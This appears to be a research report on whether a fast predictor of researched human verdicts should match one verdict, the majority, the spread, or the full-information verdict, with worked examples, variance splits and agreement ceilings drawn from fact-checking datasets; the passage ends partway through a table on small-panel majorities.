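# What a fast predictor of researched human judgments should be trained to match: one verdict, the usual verdict, the spread of verdicts, or the verdict on all the evidence

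## Why the same question can get different researched verdicts

A researched verdict is the answer a person gives to a question after searching for evidence and weighing it. Fact-checkers produce such verdicts, as do doctors who examine a patient thoroughly before giving advice and referees who read a paper closely before rating it. Because this work can take hours, it would be useful to have a fast predictor, a model that receives only the question, does no search, and predicts what researchers would conclude. The model could be trained to match a verdict that somebody has already recorded, but a second person who researched the same question might have reached a different one.

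People who research the same claim may honestly disagree about it because they find different evidence. In May 2012 Mitt Romney, then a presidential candidate, told the Christian Broadcasting Network that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but had "actually cut it". Jacobson (2012), in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, checked the remark for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Anyone can guess in a few seconds whether the remark is true, but most people would have to look things up to be confident, and what they found would depend on where they looked. One person might compare the state's total budgets from the first year of Romney's term to the last. Another might find a news report about cuts in a single year, stop there, and reach a different verdict.

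### Where the problem comes from

*Predicting Slow Judgments*, by Ought, an organisation working on machine learning for deliberation, also uses Romney's claim as its example. It describes a project that Ought ran with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and 2018. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) called a judgment fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less, and slow if it may involve lengthy reasoning, research or discussion with other people. Ought estimated that a single slow judgment could take five hours, so the team collected fast judgments and used them to help predict the slow ones.

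This matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want, because developers train systems on stand-ins for what people would conclude after research. A video site may tune its recommendations to clicks and likes, although a student would rather have a lecture that somebody has checked against its sources. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides on the project, Evans warned that a system optimised for easily collected signals might do well at first by the standard of slow judgments but would ultimately diverge from them. Human ratings have the same weakness. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error in the judgments used for training. A model that predicted researched verdicts well would be a better stand-in,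 but only if it is clear which verdict it should predict. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this difficulty for oversight schemes that break a hard task into subtasks. These schemes assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts will probably still disagree about some of them.

### Evidence sets and the verdict distribution

Evans and colleagues wrote a judgment as h(q, u, t), a probability that depends on the question q, the person u and the time t. In Evans's example, Alice gives the Romney claim a 50% probability of being true after 20 seconds, 20% after 320 seconds, and 0% after long research. The notation has no symbol for the evidence Alice happened to find. If her search had brought up a different page first, she might have reached a different probability in the same amount of time.

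People who check the same claim often rely on different pages. *CoVERT* (2022) is a collection of 300 tweets about COVID-19 that crowdworkers fact-checked, linking to the evidence they used. Two or more workers linked to the same resource for only 78 of the tweets. The way a task is set can add to this variation. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), annotators were instructed to come back once they had found suitable evidence, and did not have to look at every document first. People can also disagree about the same evidence. In five *CoVERT* cases, workers gave the same link but disagreed about whether it supported or refuted the claim.

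Some notation keeps these two sources of disagreement apart. Let x be the question. Let E be the evidence set, meaning what one researcher happened to find before giving a verdict, and let V be the verdict, with v standing for a particular value such as "true". The verdict distribution p(v | x) is the share of researchers who would give verdict v if many of them researched x independently. It is an average over evidence sets:

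p(v | x) = Σ_E p(E | x) · p(v | x, E)

The first factor is the probability that a researcher ends up with evidence set E. The second is the probability that a researcher who has E gives the verdict v. The share of "true" verdicts is the average of how often researchers with each possible evidence set say "true", weighted by how often searches produce that set.

Evidence variance is the disagreement that comes from researchers finding different evidence (E), as when two people disagree about Romney because one found the budget totals and the other found a news report. Judge variance is the disagreement that remains when researchers have the same evidence, as with the five disputed links.

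A verdict distribution depends on who the researchers are, how much time they have, and what tools they use. For the Romney claim, crowdworkers with a few minutes and a search engine will probably have a different distribution from professional fact-checkers with a day and a telephone. Anyone who writes p(v | x) has to specify these conditions first.

### Four things a predictor could match

The simplest target is a single verdict, V, drawn from p(v | x). The predictor succeeds if it matches what one researcher said on one occasion. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* used this kind of target, a given person's slow judgment. In a later project, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, human forecasters predicted what one researcher would conclude about historical claims after about 45 minutes of work on each.

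A trainer could instead aim for the modal verdict, the most common one, which is the v that maximizes p(v | x). Dataset builders approximate it by majority vote. *CoVERT*, for instance, used the verdict shared by at least two annotators as the correct label. A vote among a handful of people only estimates the modal verdict, because a small panel's majority can be unrepresentative.

If the predictor is trained to match the spread of verdicts, it must output the share of researchers who would reach each one. When 70% of researchers would say "true" and the rest "false", the correct output is "70% true, 30% false". Full confidence in "true" would be wrong, even though "true" is the usual verdict.

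The full-information verdict is the one a careful judge would give after seeing all the relevant evidence that exists. In general, we cannot work it out from p(v | x), even if we know that distribution exactly. If most researchers miss a decisive document, collecting more of their verdicts does not show what they would have said if they had read it.

A full-information verdict is still a judgment, and it can be false because the surviving evidence may be misleading or incomplete. Evans gave two reasons for not aiming at the truth directly. The slow judgments we ultimately want to predict depend on preferences, which are not objectively true or false, and the labels available for political claims are only expert judgments, some of them wrong. Evans and colleagues likewise treat the PolitiFact rulings they used as ground truth as only especially slow expert judgments. In this report's notation,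 each ruling is another draw of V, from a pool of researchers who probably find more evidence.

### One hundred claims that look true

Suppose 100 claims look alike to a fast predictor, and all of them look true. Nothing refutes 60 of the claims, and every researcher says "true" for those. For each of the other 40, one archived document refutes the claim. Each researcher has a 0.3 probability of finding that document, independently of the other researchers. Those who find it say "false", and those who miss it say "true".

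On each of the 40 refuted claims there are two evidence sets that matter, one with the document and one without. The formula gives

p("true" | x) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

so the modal verdict is "true". A careful judge with all the evidence has the document, so the full-information verdict is "false".

| Target | The 60 claims that nothing refutes | The 40 claims that a document refutes |
|---|---|---|
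| Single verdict | "true" every time | "true" with probability 0.7, "false" with probability 0.3 |
| Modal verdict | "true" | "true" |
| Verdict distribution | 100% "true" | 70% "true", 30% "false" |
| Full-information verdict | "true" | "false" |

Everyone who reads the document in the example interprets it the same way, so judge variance is zero and all the disagreement is evidence variance. If one researcher checks each of the 100 claims, the expected number of "true" verdicts is 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.7 = 88, and 28 of those are for claims that the document refutes.

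Everyone says "true" on 60 of the claims, and 70% do on the other 40, so no single claim has an 88% share of "true" verdicts. The 88% is the best forecast for a predictor that cannot distinguish the two groups. If s is everything the predictor can detect about a question, its best forecast is the average of p(v | x) over all questions with the same s. Here that average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

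Statisticians know this gap from other settings. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people, 60% of whom have it. The classifier is calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match the frequencies among the cases that receive them. Yet everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. Grouping loss is the extra loss from giving the same forecast to cases with different probabilities. The paper distinguishes it from two other parts of a predictor's total loss: calibration loss, which comes from stated probabilities that do not match the frequencies, and irreducible loss, which would remain even if the predictor gave each case its own true probability.

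For researched verdicts, irreducible loss comes from researchers who would disagree about the same question, and grouping loss comes from a predictor that cannot tell one question from another. A record with one verdict per question doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each. The example produces about 88 "true" verdicts and 12 "false" ones, but 100 claims would produce the same counts if 88% of researchers called each claim "true".

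### How to score a prediction

The simplest measure is 0-1 accuracy, the fraction of predictions that match the verdict that occurred. It doesn't measure confidence. A predictor that gives "true" a probability of 0.51 gets the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99, because both answer "true".

Log loss and the Brier score do use the stated probability, and lower values are better for both. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the verdict that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. It is infinite if the probability was 0. The Brier score is the squared difference (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of "true" and y is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". It never exceeds 1, so one confident mistake raises an average Brier score far less than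 an average log loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues, among others, add up the squared differences for every possible verdict, which doubles the score when there are two. The Brier scores here use the single difference.

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting. For one of the 40 refuted claims, researchers say "true" 70% of the time, so a predictor that reports 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 worsens the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 1 worsens it to 0.30. Expected log loss goes from 0.61 to 0.76 and then to infinity. Expected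 0-1 accuracy is 70% for all three reports, so it does not reward honest reporting.

Proper scores such as log loss and the Brier score all rank the true distribution first, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters in different orders, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. A predictor that is slightly off everywhere may do better on log loss than one that is usually exact but occasionally overconfident, and do worse on the Brier score.

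Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share one would expect from two raters who give each answer as often as they do now but without any connection between them, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In an example from the teaching text *Measurement in Health and Disease*, one observer says "no" in 80 cases out of 100 and another says "no" every time. They agree on 80% of the cases, but kappa is 0 because the second observer's answers don't depend on the case. Similarly, a fast predictor that answers "true" to all 100 claims in the running example matches 88% of single verdicts but has a kappa of 0.

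Cohen's kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if they give one answer much more often than the other. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, report on two veterinary examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but both said "yes" to nearly all of them, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. So when most claims in a set are true, a low kappa may reflect that imbalance as much as any failure of the raters or the predictor, and percentage agreement should be reported alongside it.

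## Measuring how much disagreement comes from the evidence found

A file of researched verdicts mixes evidence variance with judge variance, because each researcher both found the evidence and judged it. Separating the two takes a two-stage experiment. In the search stage, several people research each question independently, and software logs every query they type and every page they open. In the judging stage, each evidence set goes to several fresh judges who have never researched the question. They don't search for more evidence or learn the original researcher's verdict.

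When judges share the same evidence, their disagreement comes only from variation in judging. When their evidence differs, that becomes a second source of disagreement, so the difference between the two disagreement rates shows how much the evidence contributes.

The log has to include pages that a researcher read and rejected, and searches that turned up nothing, since both may have influenced the verdict. The judges should come from the same pool as the researchers. Using the researchers' own verdicts would take less work, but there is only one per evidence set, and how a person searches may be correlated with how they judge. Someone who doubts a claim may look for refutations and also read ambiguous pages as refutations. Having other people judge the evidence removes this correlation. If the researchers' own verdicts vary much more than the fresh judges' verdicts, the cause is probably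 either this correlation or something missing from the log.

### Splitting the variance

Let V be 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and let q(E) be the probability that a judge with evidence set E says "true". By the law of total variance, a standard identity in probability theory,

Var(V | x) = Var[q(E)] + Mean[q(E) · (1 − q(E))]

The variance and the mean on the right are taken over evidence sets, weighted by how often searches produce them. Var[q(E)] is the evidence variance, which is large when some evidence sets make "true" likely and others make it unlikely. The remaining term is the judge variance, because a two-valued verdict that is "true" with probability q has variance q(1 − q).

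Take one of the 40 refuted claims from the running example, where each researcher finds the decisive document with probability 0.3, but suppose now that people sometimes misjudge what they have. Those who find the document say "false" 90% of the time, and those who miss it say "false" 10% of the time. The overall probability of "true" is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, and the pieces are:

- total variance: 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244
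- evidence variance: 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.66)² + 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.66)² = 0.1344
- judge variance: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Evidence variance is 60% of the total.

An experimenter can't observe q(E) directly but can estimate the evidence variance by counting disagreements. For a two-valued verdict, the chance that two independent verdicts differ is twice the variance. In this case, judges with independently collected evidence sets would disagree 44.88% of the time, and judges who share a set would disagree 18% of the time. Half the difference between these rates is the evidence variance, 0.1344.

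Averaging the verdicts on each evidence set and taking the variance of those averages overstates the evidence variance, because an average over a few judges is noisy. With five judges per set, the expected result is 0.1344 + 0.09/5 = 0.1524. With one judge per set, it is 0.2244, because all the judge variance is counted as evidence variance.

A small evidence variance doesn't mean that people are finding what matters. If only 1% of researchers found the document, the evidence variance would drop to about 0.006, because nearly everyone would miss it and nearly everyone would have much the same evidence. (Pooling what all the researchers found, to approximate the full-information verdict, is a separate task.)

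### Annotators who chose the same evidence

The largest body of human data comes from *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 87,026 claims from Wikipedia. One group of annotators wrote the claims, and other people checked them by searching Wikipedia freely. The checkers highlighted the sentences and table cells they relied on and labelled each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information. Two or three people checked some of the claims for quality control, and their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.65.

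Pairs of checkers highlighted identical evidence on 42% of the claims. On those claims, verdict agreement was 0.92, and Aly and colleagues concluded that differences in evidence cause most of the disagreement.

The share of disagreement that comes from the evidence found depends on what the 0.92 measures, which the paper doesn't specify. If it is kappa, disagreement relative to chance falls from 0.35 to 0.08 when the evidence is the same, and evidence would account for 77% of it. If it is the plain percentage of matching verdicts, the kappa of 0.65 has to be converted to a percentage first. About 56% of the claims are supported, 39% are refuted and 5% lack information, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 47% of the time, and a kappa of 0.65 corresponds to roughly 81% agreement. Disagreement then falls from 19% to 8%, and evidence accounts for about 57%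 of it.

Both calculations assume that people given identical evidence on the other claims would agree just as often. They probably wouldn't, because nobody assigned the evidence at random. If a claim is easy because it rests on one number in one table, two checkers will probably both highlight that cell and read it correctly, so their evidence and verdicts will both match. On a hard claim, neither may match, even if the evidence has no effect on the verdict.

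The instructions also let a checker's verdict influence which evidence they highlighted. To call a claim supported, a checker had to highlight evidence for every part of it, but refuting one part was enough to call it refuted. If two people read the same pages and one overlooks a wrong date, that person will highlight support for the whole claim, while the other will highlight only the date. They will appear to have found different evidence, although they disagreed in judging the same pages. The team logged search terms and clicks, so comparing the pages people opened, rather than the passages they highlighted, might separate differences in the evidence found from differences in judgment.

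The team's review of the disagreements suggests that differences in evidence caused some but not all of them. In a third of the disagreements between two checkers, one person had chosen "not enough information", a label that fits only 5% of the claims. This looks like evidence variance, with one person finding something the other didn't. The rest were contradictions, which the team traced to miscounted table cells, overlooked details in long claims, pages that were hard to find, and simple slips. Of these causes, only the hard-to-find pages are clearly a matter of evidence, since a checker can miscount the cells of a table that both checkers have open.

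Aly and colleagues also mention *TabFact*, whose annotators received the correct table and only had to judge the claim. Its kappa was 0.75. If FEVEROUS checkers had agreed as closely when given the evidence, differences in the evidence they found would account for only about 29% of their disagreement. This comparison is loose because the two collections contain different claims, but it has the advantage that TabFact's annotators didn't choose what to look at.

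### Opposite verdicts from the same document

For *BEAR-FACT*, the collection behind *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, nine computational linguistics students and ten people with a biomedical background used the research database PubMed to check the same ten medical claims from tweets. Average pairwise kappa was 0.24 among the students and 0.22 in the biomedical group, so expertise did not make individuals agree more. Majority votes were more consistent, and the two groups' majorities matched on eight of the ten claims. On the other two, the biomedical group found support where the students found nothing.

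The researchers compared the documents each pair of people had cited, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents both cited divided by the number at least one cited. Among the medically trained, pairs who both called a claim supported shared at least one document 33% of the time, compared with 30% for pairs who reached opposite verdicts. Among the students, the average similarity was higher for pairs who reached opposite verdicts (0.38) than for pairs who both answered "supported" (0.31).

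If the choice of document largely determined the verdict, people with opposite verdicts would rarely cite the same document. Here, citing the same document hardly predicted agreement, which suggests a lot of judge variance. But the figures come from only ten claims. "Partially supported" and "partially refuted" also count as a contradiction, though annotators could reasonably choose either label when a document covers a narrower question than the claim does.

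The set-up probably also reduced evidence variance. Everyone started with a ready-made query listing the medical terms in the claim, such as "(H2 blocker) AND (SpO2)", and was told to go through the first five results before trying anything else. Trained annotators found evidence for 1,001 of the 1,448 claims in the full collection, and the ready-made query was enough for 757 of those. People who had to write their own queries would presumably have found more varied documents.

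People can also reach the same verdict from different evidence. In a trial run on ten claims, two trained annotators agreed on every verdict, yet the average similarity of their documents was only 0.29 for the claims they both called supported. When many papers support the same claim, a person will reach the same verdict whichever one they find. In the formula, q(E) is then the same for every set of evidence, so Var[q(E)] is zero however much the sets differ.

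Three crowdworkers checked each tweet in *CoVERT*, and their average kappa was 0.44. Workers could give up on a claim after two minutes of searching, and 84 of the 126 disagreements were between a worker who had found evidence and one who had not. In the other 42, one worker chose "supports" and another chose "refutes". One of the five disputed links led to a hearing-health website, and two workers drew opposite conclusions from it about whether COVID-19 can cause tinnitus and dizziness.

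An experimenter can isolate judge variance by giving every judge the same material. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) did this in *VERISCORE* while developing an automatic measure of factual accuracy. They searched Google for each of 50 claims from text written by language models and showed three annotators the same list of up to ten results per claim. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, and two of the three agreed on another 14%, so a randomly chosen pair would have disagreed about 13% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.73.

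This covers only the judging stage of the experiment, with no search stage for comparison, so it can't show how much disagreement comes from the evidence found. It does show that annotators can disagree somewhat about short factual claims even when they see identical evidence. Many of the results were inconclusive, often because they confirmed the parts of a claim but not the connection between them, and annotators then have to decide how much they may infer.

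### Experiments that change what people see

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, came closer to running both stages. They recruited liberal and conservative crowdworkers to judge 374 news-like articles and randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions. Some workers only read the article, some also searched for evidence themselves, and some did not search but reviewed links that other workers had found.

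Both searching and reviewing shared links improved the workers' judgments and reduced partisan bias. Workers who only read the article all had the same evidence, so their disagreements were judge variance. With so little evidence, people presumably rely on guesses and political loyalties, which differ from person to person. Searching introduces evidence variance, but if it makes people rely less on their politics, it also removes some judge variance.

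Comparing separate searches with shared links doesn't isolate the disagreement that comes from finding different evidence. People who search for themselves do more work than people who read a list of links, and those willing to search may have differed from the rest. Shared links can also mislead everyone in the same direction, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate. And judging whether an article is misleading, as people did here, leaves more to opinion than checking a number in a table.

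Searching can also shift verdicts in a particular direction. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged popular news articles with or without searching online. In the first, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their verdict to "true", while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". The effect was about as large when people searched three to six months after publication.

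In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The increase was concentrated among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable news sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the articles than people who hadn't searched. Participants chose their own search terms, so these groups may have differed in other ways, and Aslett and colleagues don't treat the comparison as causal.

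What people typed strongly affected what they saw. When a query contained the headline or web address of the false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% for other queries. One article blamed lockdowns and vaccine mandates for an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable result 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without the word "engineered" never did. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline. Using fresh judges is meant to break this link between the searcher and the search.

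These results show that evidence affects verdicts, but not that evidence variance is large. Compared with people who hadn't searched, those with unreliable results differed by 0.29 standard deviations and those with very reliable results by 0.01. A gap of 0.28 standard deviations between two groups accounts for at most about 2% of the variance in their verdicts. A shift in the average can matter a great deal for public health and still account for little of the disagreement between individuals. The reliability of news sites is a crude description of an evidence set, though, because two people with equally reliable results may have read quite different things.

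Searching doesn't always raise belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants watched misinforming videos and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone can't explain the difference, because searching increased belief in false articles about COVID-19 in the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues. The effect of searching more likely depends on the particular claim and what a search for it returns.

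Six professional fact-checkers also rated the articles for the first three of these experiments, and a different six rated the articles for the last two. They didn't agree especially well either, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 across all their ratings. Without a log of what each of them read, we can't tell how much of that disagreement came from the evidence they found and how much from how they judged it.

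### Repeated runs of an AI research agent

AI research agents are systems built on language models that search the web over several steps and then write an answer. They make this kind of experiment much easier, because a researcher can run the same agent on the same question many times and control which parts of it behave randomly. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 questions, with ten runs of each.

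Their agent repeatedly writes a search query, summarises the results, and updates its conclusions, which they call inference. By the law of total variance, the variance after each step is the variance inherited from earlier steps plus whatever the current step adds. To see which part adds the most variance, the team used temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. They raised it for one part at one step and kept it at zero everywhere else. The search service was designed to return the same results for the same query.

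For answers, their measure of variance equals the probability that two runs give different answers. For citations, it rises as two runs share fewer sources. With the temperature at 1, the results were:

| Part of the agent made random | Answers, step 1 | Citations, step 1 | Answers, step 3 | Citations, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing queries | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Summarising results | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
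| Inference | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Randomness in inference produced more variation than randomness in the queries, and randomness at the beginning produced more than randomness near the end. Findings, the individual factual statements in the agent's reports, varied more than citations, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.44. Zhai and colleagues take this to mean that the agent retrieves fairly consistent sources and introduces much of the variation when it processes them.

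This does not necessarily contradict the conclusion drawn from FEVEROUS, because inference is not the same thing as judge variance. When the agent draws a different conclusion at step 1, it searches for different things at steps 2 and 3. The citations show this, since randomness in early inference changed the sources more (0.59) than randomness in the early queries did (0.46). If fresh judges received the evidence sets from those runs, part of what Zhai and colleagues attribute to inference would count as evidence variance. The same is probably true of people. For example, a researcher who decides after one page that Romney's claim is about total budgets will look up budget totals from then on.

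Inference at the last step affects the search less, so it is closer to pure judging. The ranking is less stable at this step. At a temperature of 1, inference still produced more varied answers than the queries did, but at 0.5 the queries produced slightly more variation (0.36 versus 0.32). With 20 questions, differences of this size could be noise.

The team also tried to make an agent more consistent, using a larger model and 20 harder questions. Two runs of the unmodified agent gave different answers 62% of the time. This fell to 52% when the agent had to write its inferences in a fixed format, and to 50% when it instead generated several sets of early queries and kept only the queries that appeared in every set. So making the search more consistent reduced disagreement about as much as making the inferences more consistent. Combining both changes with a fixed format for summaries reduced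 disagreement to 38% and raised accuracy from 24% to 36%.

Repeated runs of one model also leave out much of what makes people disagree, so the figures for agents don't carry over to a pool of people. The model has the same training and habits in every run, whereas two human researchers bring different knowledge and standards of proof.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite, that evidence matters far more than reasoning. The study asked 15 language models to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale. It scored the answers with macro F1, which combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives a label) and recall (how many cases with that label it catches) into a score for each label, then averages those scores. With only the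 claim and the speaker's name, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. With summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best of them reached 0.90. Without the summaries, models built for step-by-step reasoning did only slightly better than standard ones.

They concluded that the models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't establish this, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries supplied included the one for the matching article 98% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the answer. Web search has a milder version of the same problem. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but nearly half of that model's responses linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the rating. In a judging stage, the evidence sets would have to leave out anybody else's verdict on the question, or the judges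 will agree because they copied it.

The effect of web search depended heavily on which model was searching. OpenAI's models did better with web access, but Google's search-enabled models did worse than the same models without it and hardly ever cited a page. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones search better, so the scores themselves are out of date.

### What the wording of a question gives away

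A fast predictor gets none of the evidence, so it matters how well the question alone predicts what a search will find. Aly and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to predict verdicts from the text of the claims. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering "supported".

The gain is tiny partly because of how the team made the claims. They required equal numbers of supported and refuted claims for one of the three types and checked that no words in the claims were strongly associated with a verdict. In *FEVER*, an earlier collection with less protection against such clues, a similar model scored about 62%, where always guessing the same verdict would have scored 33%. We can't infer much from either figure about claims that people make in ordinary life. A larger model might also do better on FEVEROUS by remembering Wikipedia.

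*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* uses claims from real tweets. The researchers trained a model to predict from the claim alone whether annotators would find any evidence. Its F1 was 0.82 for verifiable claims, which the researchers describe as surprisingly successful, and 0.27 for unverifiable ones. But annotators found evidence for 69% of the claims, so labeling every claim verifiable would also give an F1 of about 0.82 on the verifiable ones.

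The unverifiable claims are the better test. When the model predicted that a search would fail, it was right 52% of the time, compared with a base rate of 31%, but it caught only 18% of the failures. A claim's wording does give some clues to the outcome. Claims that one thing causes another were mostly supported, while claims that one thing does not cause another were mostly either refuted or left without evidence. Verifiable claims also tended to use specific medical terms, and unverifiable ones more general vocabulary. The model seems to have relied too heavily on this difference in vocabulary. It wrongly predicted that annotators would find evidence on whether the drug NAC is unsafe in pregnancy, and that they would find none on whether fear weakens the immune system.

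## Calculating the highest agreement possible with each target

A fast predictor that matches 70% of recorded verdicts may have a lot of room to improve, or it may already be doing as well as any predictor could. To tell which, we need its agreement ceiling, the highest agreement with the target that any predictor could reach with the same information. The ceiling depends on the target and on what the predictor can detect about each question.

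### Single verdicts

Suppose the predictor names one verdict for each question and we score it against what one researcher said. As before, s is everything the predictor can detect about a question, and p(v | s) is the average of the verdict distributions of all the questions that share the same s. A predictor that answers v on those questions will be right with probability p(v | s), so it can't do better than to name the most probable verdict every time. Averaged over questions, its ceiling is

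Mean[max_v p(v | s)]

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) expresses the same result as an error rate. If the correct label for each text is the one given by a randomly chosen annotator, the lowest possible error rate is one minus the probability of the text's most likely label, averaged over all texts.

Now let a second researcher take the predictor's place. Two researchers who work independently both answer v with probability p(v | x)², so they agree on question x with probability Σ_v p(v | x)². This sum can't exceed the largest probability in the distribution:

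Σ_v p(v | x)² ≤ max_v p(v | x) · Σ_v p(v | x) = max_v p(v | x)

The inequality holds because replacing one factor in each square with the largest probability cannot decrease the sum. The equality holds because the probabilities add up to 1. If 70% of researchers would say "true", two of them agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a predictor that always outputs "true" matches 70% of them. A second researcher does worse than this predictor because they give the less common verdict 30% of the time.

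A predictor given each question's verdict distribution can therefore agree with humans more often than they agree with each other. A predictor with less information may still agree with them less often. Suppose all researchers judge the same half of a set of claims true and the other half false, and the wording doesn't indicate which are which. Any two researchers will always agree, but a predictor working from the wording alone will match their verdicts only half the time.

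### Modal verdicts, distributions and full information

A predictor that identifies the modal verdict (the one researchers reach most often) on every question matches this target 100% of the time, however much researchers disagree. The highest possible agreement is lower if the predictor can't distinguish some questions that have different modal verdicts. Within each group of indistinguishable questions, it can match at most the share that have the group's most common modal verdict. Its overall limit is the average of these shares, weighted by group size.

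When the target is the distribution of verdicts, a predictor can achieve zero error by outputting that distribution exactly. But usually the only data are single verdicts, and even the true distribution has a positive expected loss when scored against those. If a verdict can be only "true" or "false", and is "true" with probability p, the lowest possible expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is the variance of the verdict.

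For the full-information verdict f, the ceiling is Mean[max_f p(f | s)], where p(f | s) is the share of questions with that s whose full-information verdict is f. The formula doesn't include disagreement between researchers. The ceiling is 100% if the predictor's information determines the full-information verdict. If that information is useless, the ceiling is the share of the most common full-information verdict.

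### The ceilings for the 100 claims

In the running example, one document refutes each of 40 claims, and each researcher has a 0.3 probability of finding it. The table gives the expected agreement of three sets of answers with each target.

| Answers | Single verdicts | Modal verdicts | Full-information verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" for all 100 claims | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "False" for the 40 refuted claims, "true" for the rest | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
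| Another researcher's verdicts | 0.832 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The 0.88 is the overall share of "true" verdicts. The other single-verdict figures are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 for the predictor that labels the refuted claims correctly, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.832 for another researcher.

A predictor that always answers "true" agrees with a researcher more often than a second researcher does. But it matches the full-information verdict on only 60 claims, while a researcher matches it on 72, because researchers sometimes find the document. So a predictor can agree with researchers more often than they agree with each other and still be worse than any of them at judging what the evidence supports.

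Knowing which 40 claims are refuted doesn't raise single-verdict accuracy. Since 70% of researchers say "true" even on those claims, a predictor matches them most often by also saying "true", and the highest possible accuracy stays at 0.88. The knowledge does improve the Brier score. A predictor that can't distinguish the two groups does best by reporting 0.88 for every claim, for an expected score of 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. One that can distinguish them reports 1 for the 60 claims and 0.7 for the 40, for an expected score of 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084. The difference, 0.0216, is the grouping loss.

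A predictor's score against labels, even fairly accurate ones, may be a poor measure of how well it matches the full-information verdict. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes labels that match the truth on 90% of items. A perfect classifier would score 90% against them. So would a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeated all the labels' mistakes and made as many of its own on other items. A predictor of researched verdicts is at real risk of repeating the labels' mistakes, because its training teaches it to predict the researchers' verdicts even where they missed something.

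### Majorities of small panels

The 100% ceiling for modal verdicts assumes that we know the true modal verdict, but a dataset contains only the majority of a small panel. When 70% of researchers would say "true", a panel's majority is "true" with these probabilities:

| Panel size | Probability that the majority is "true" | Agreement of "true" for all 100 claims with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.880 |
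| 3 | 0.784 | 0.914 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.935 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.960 |

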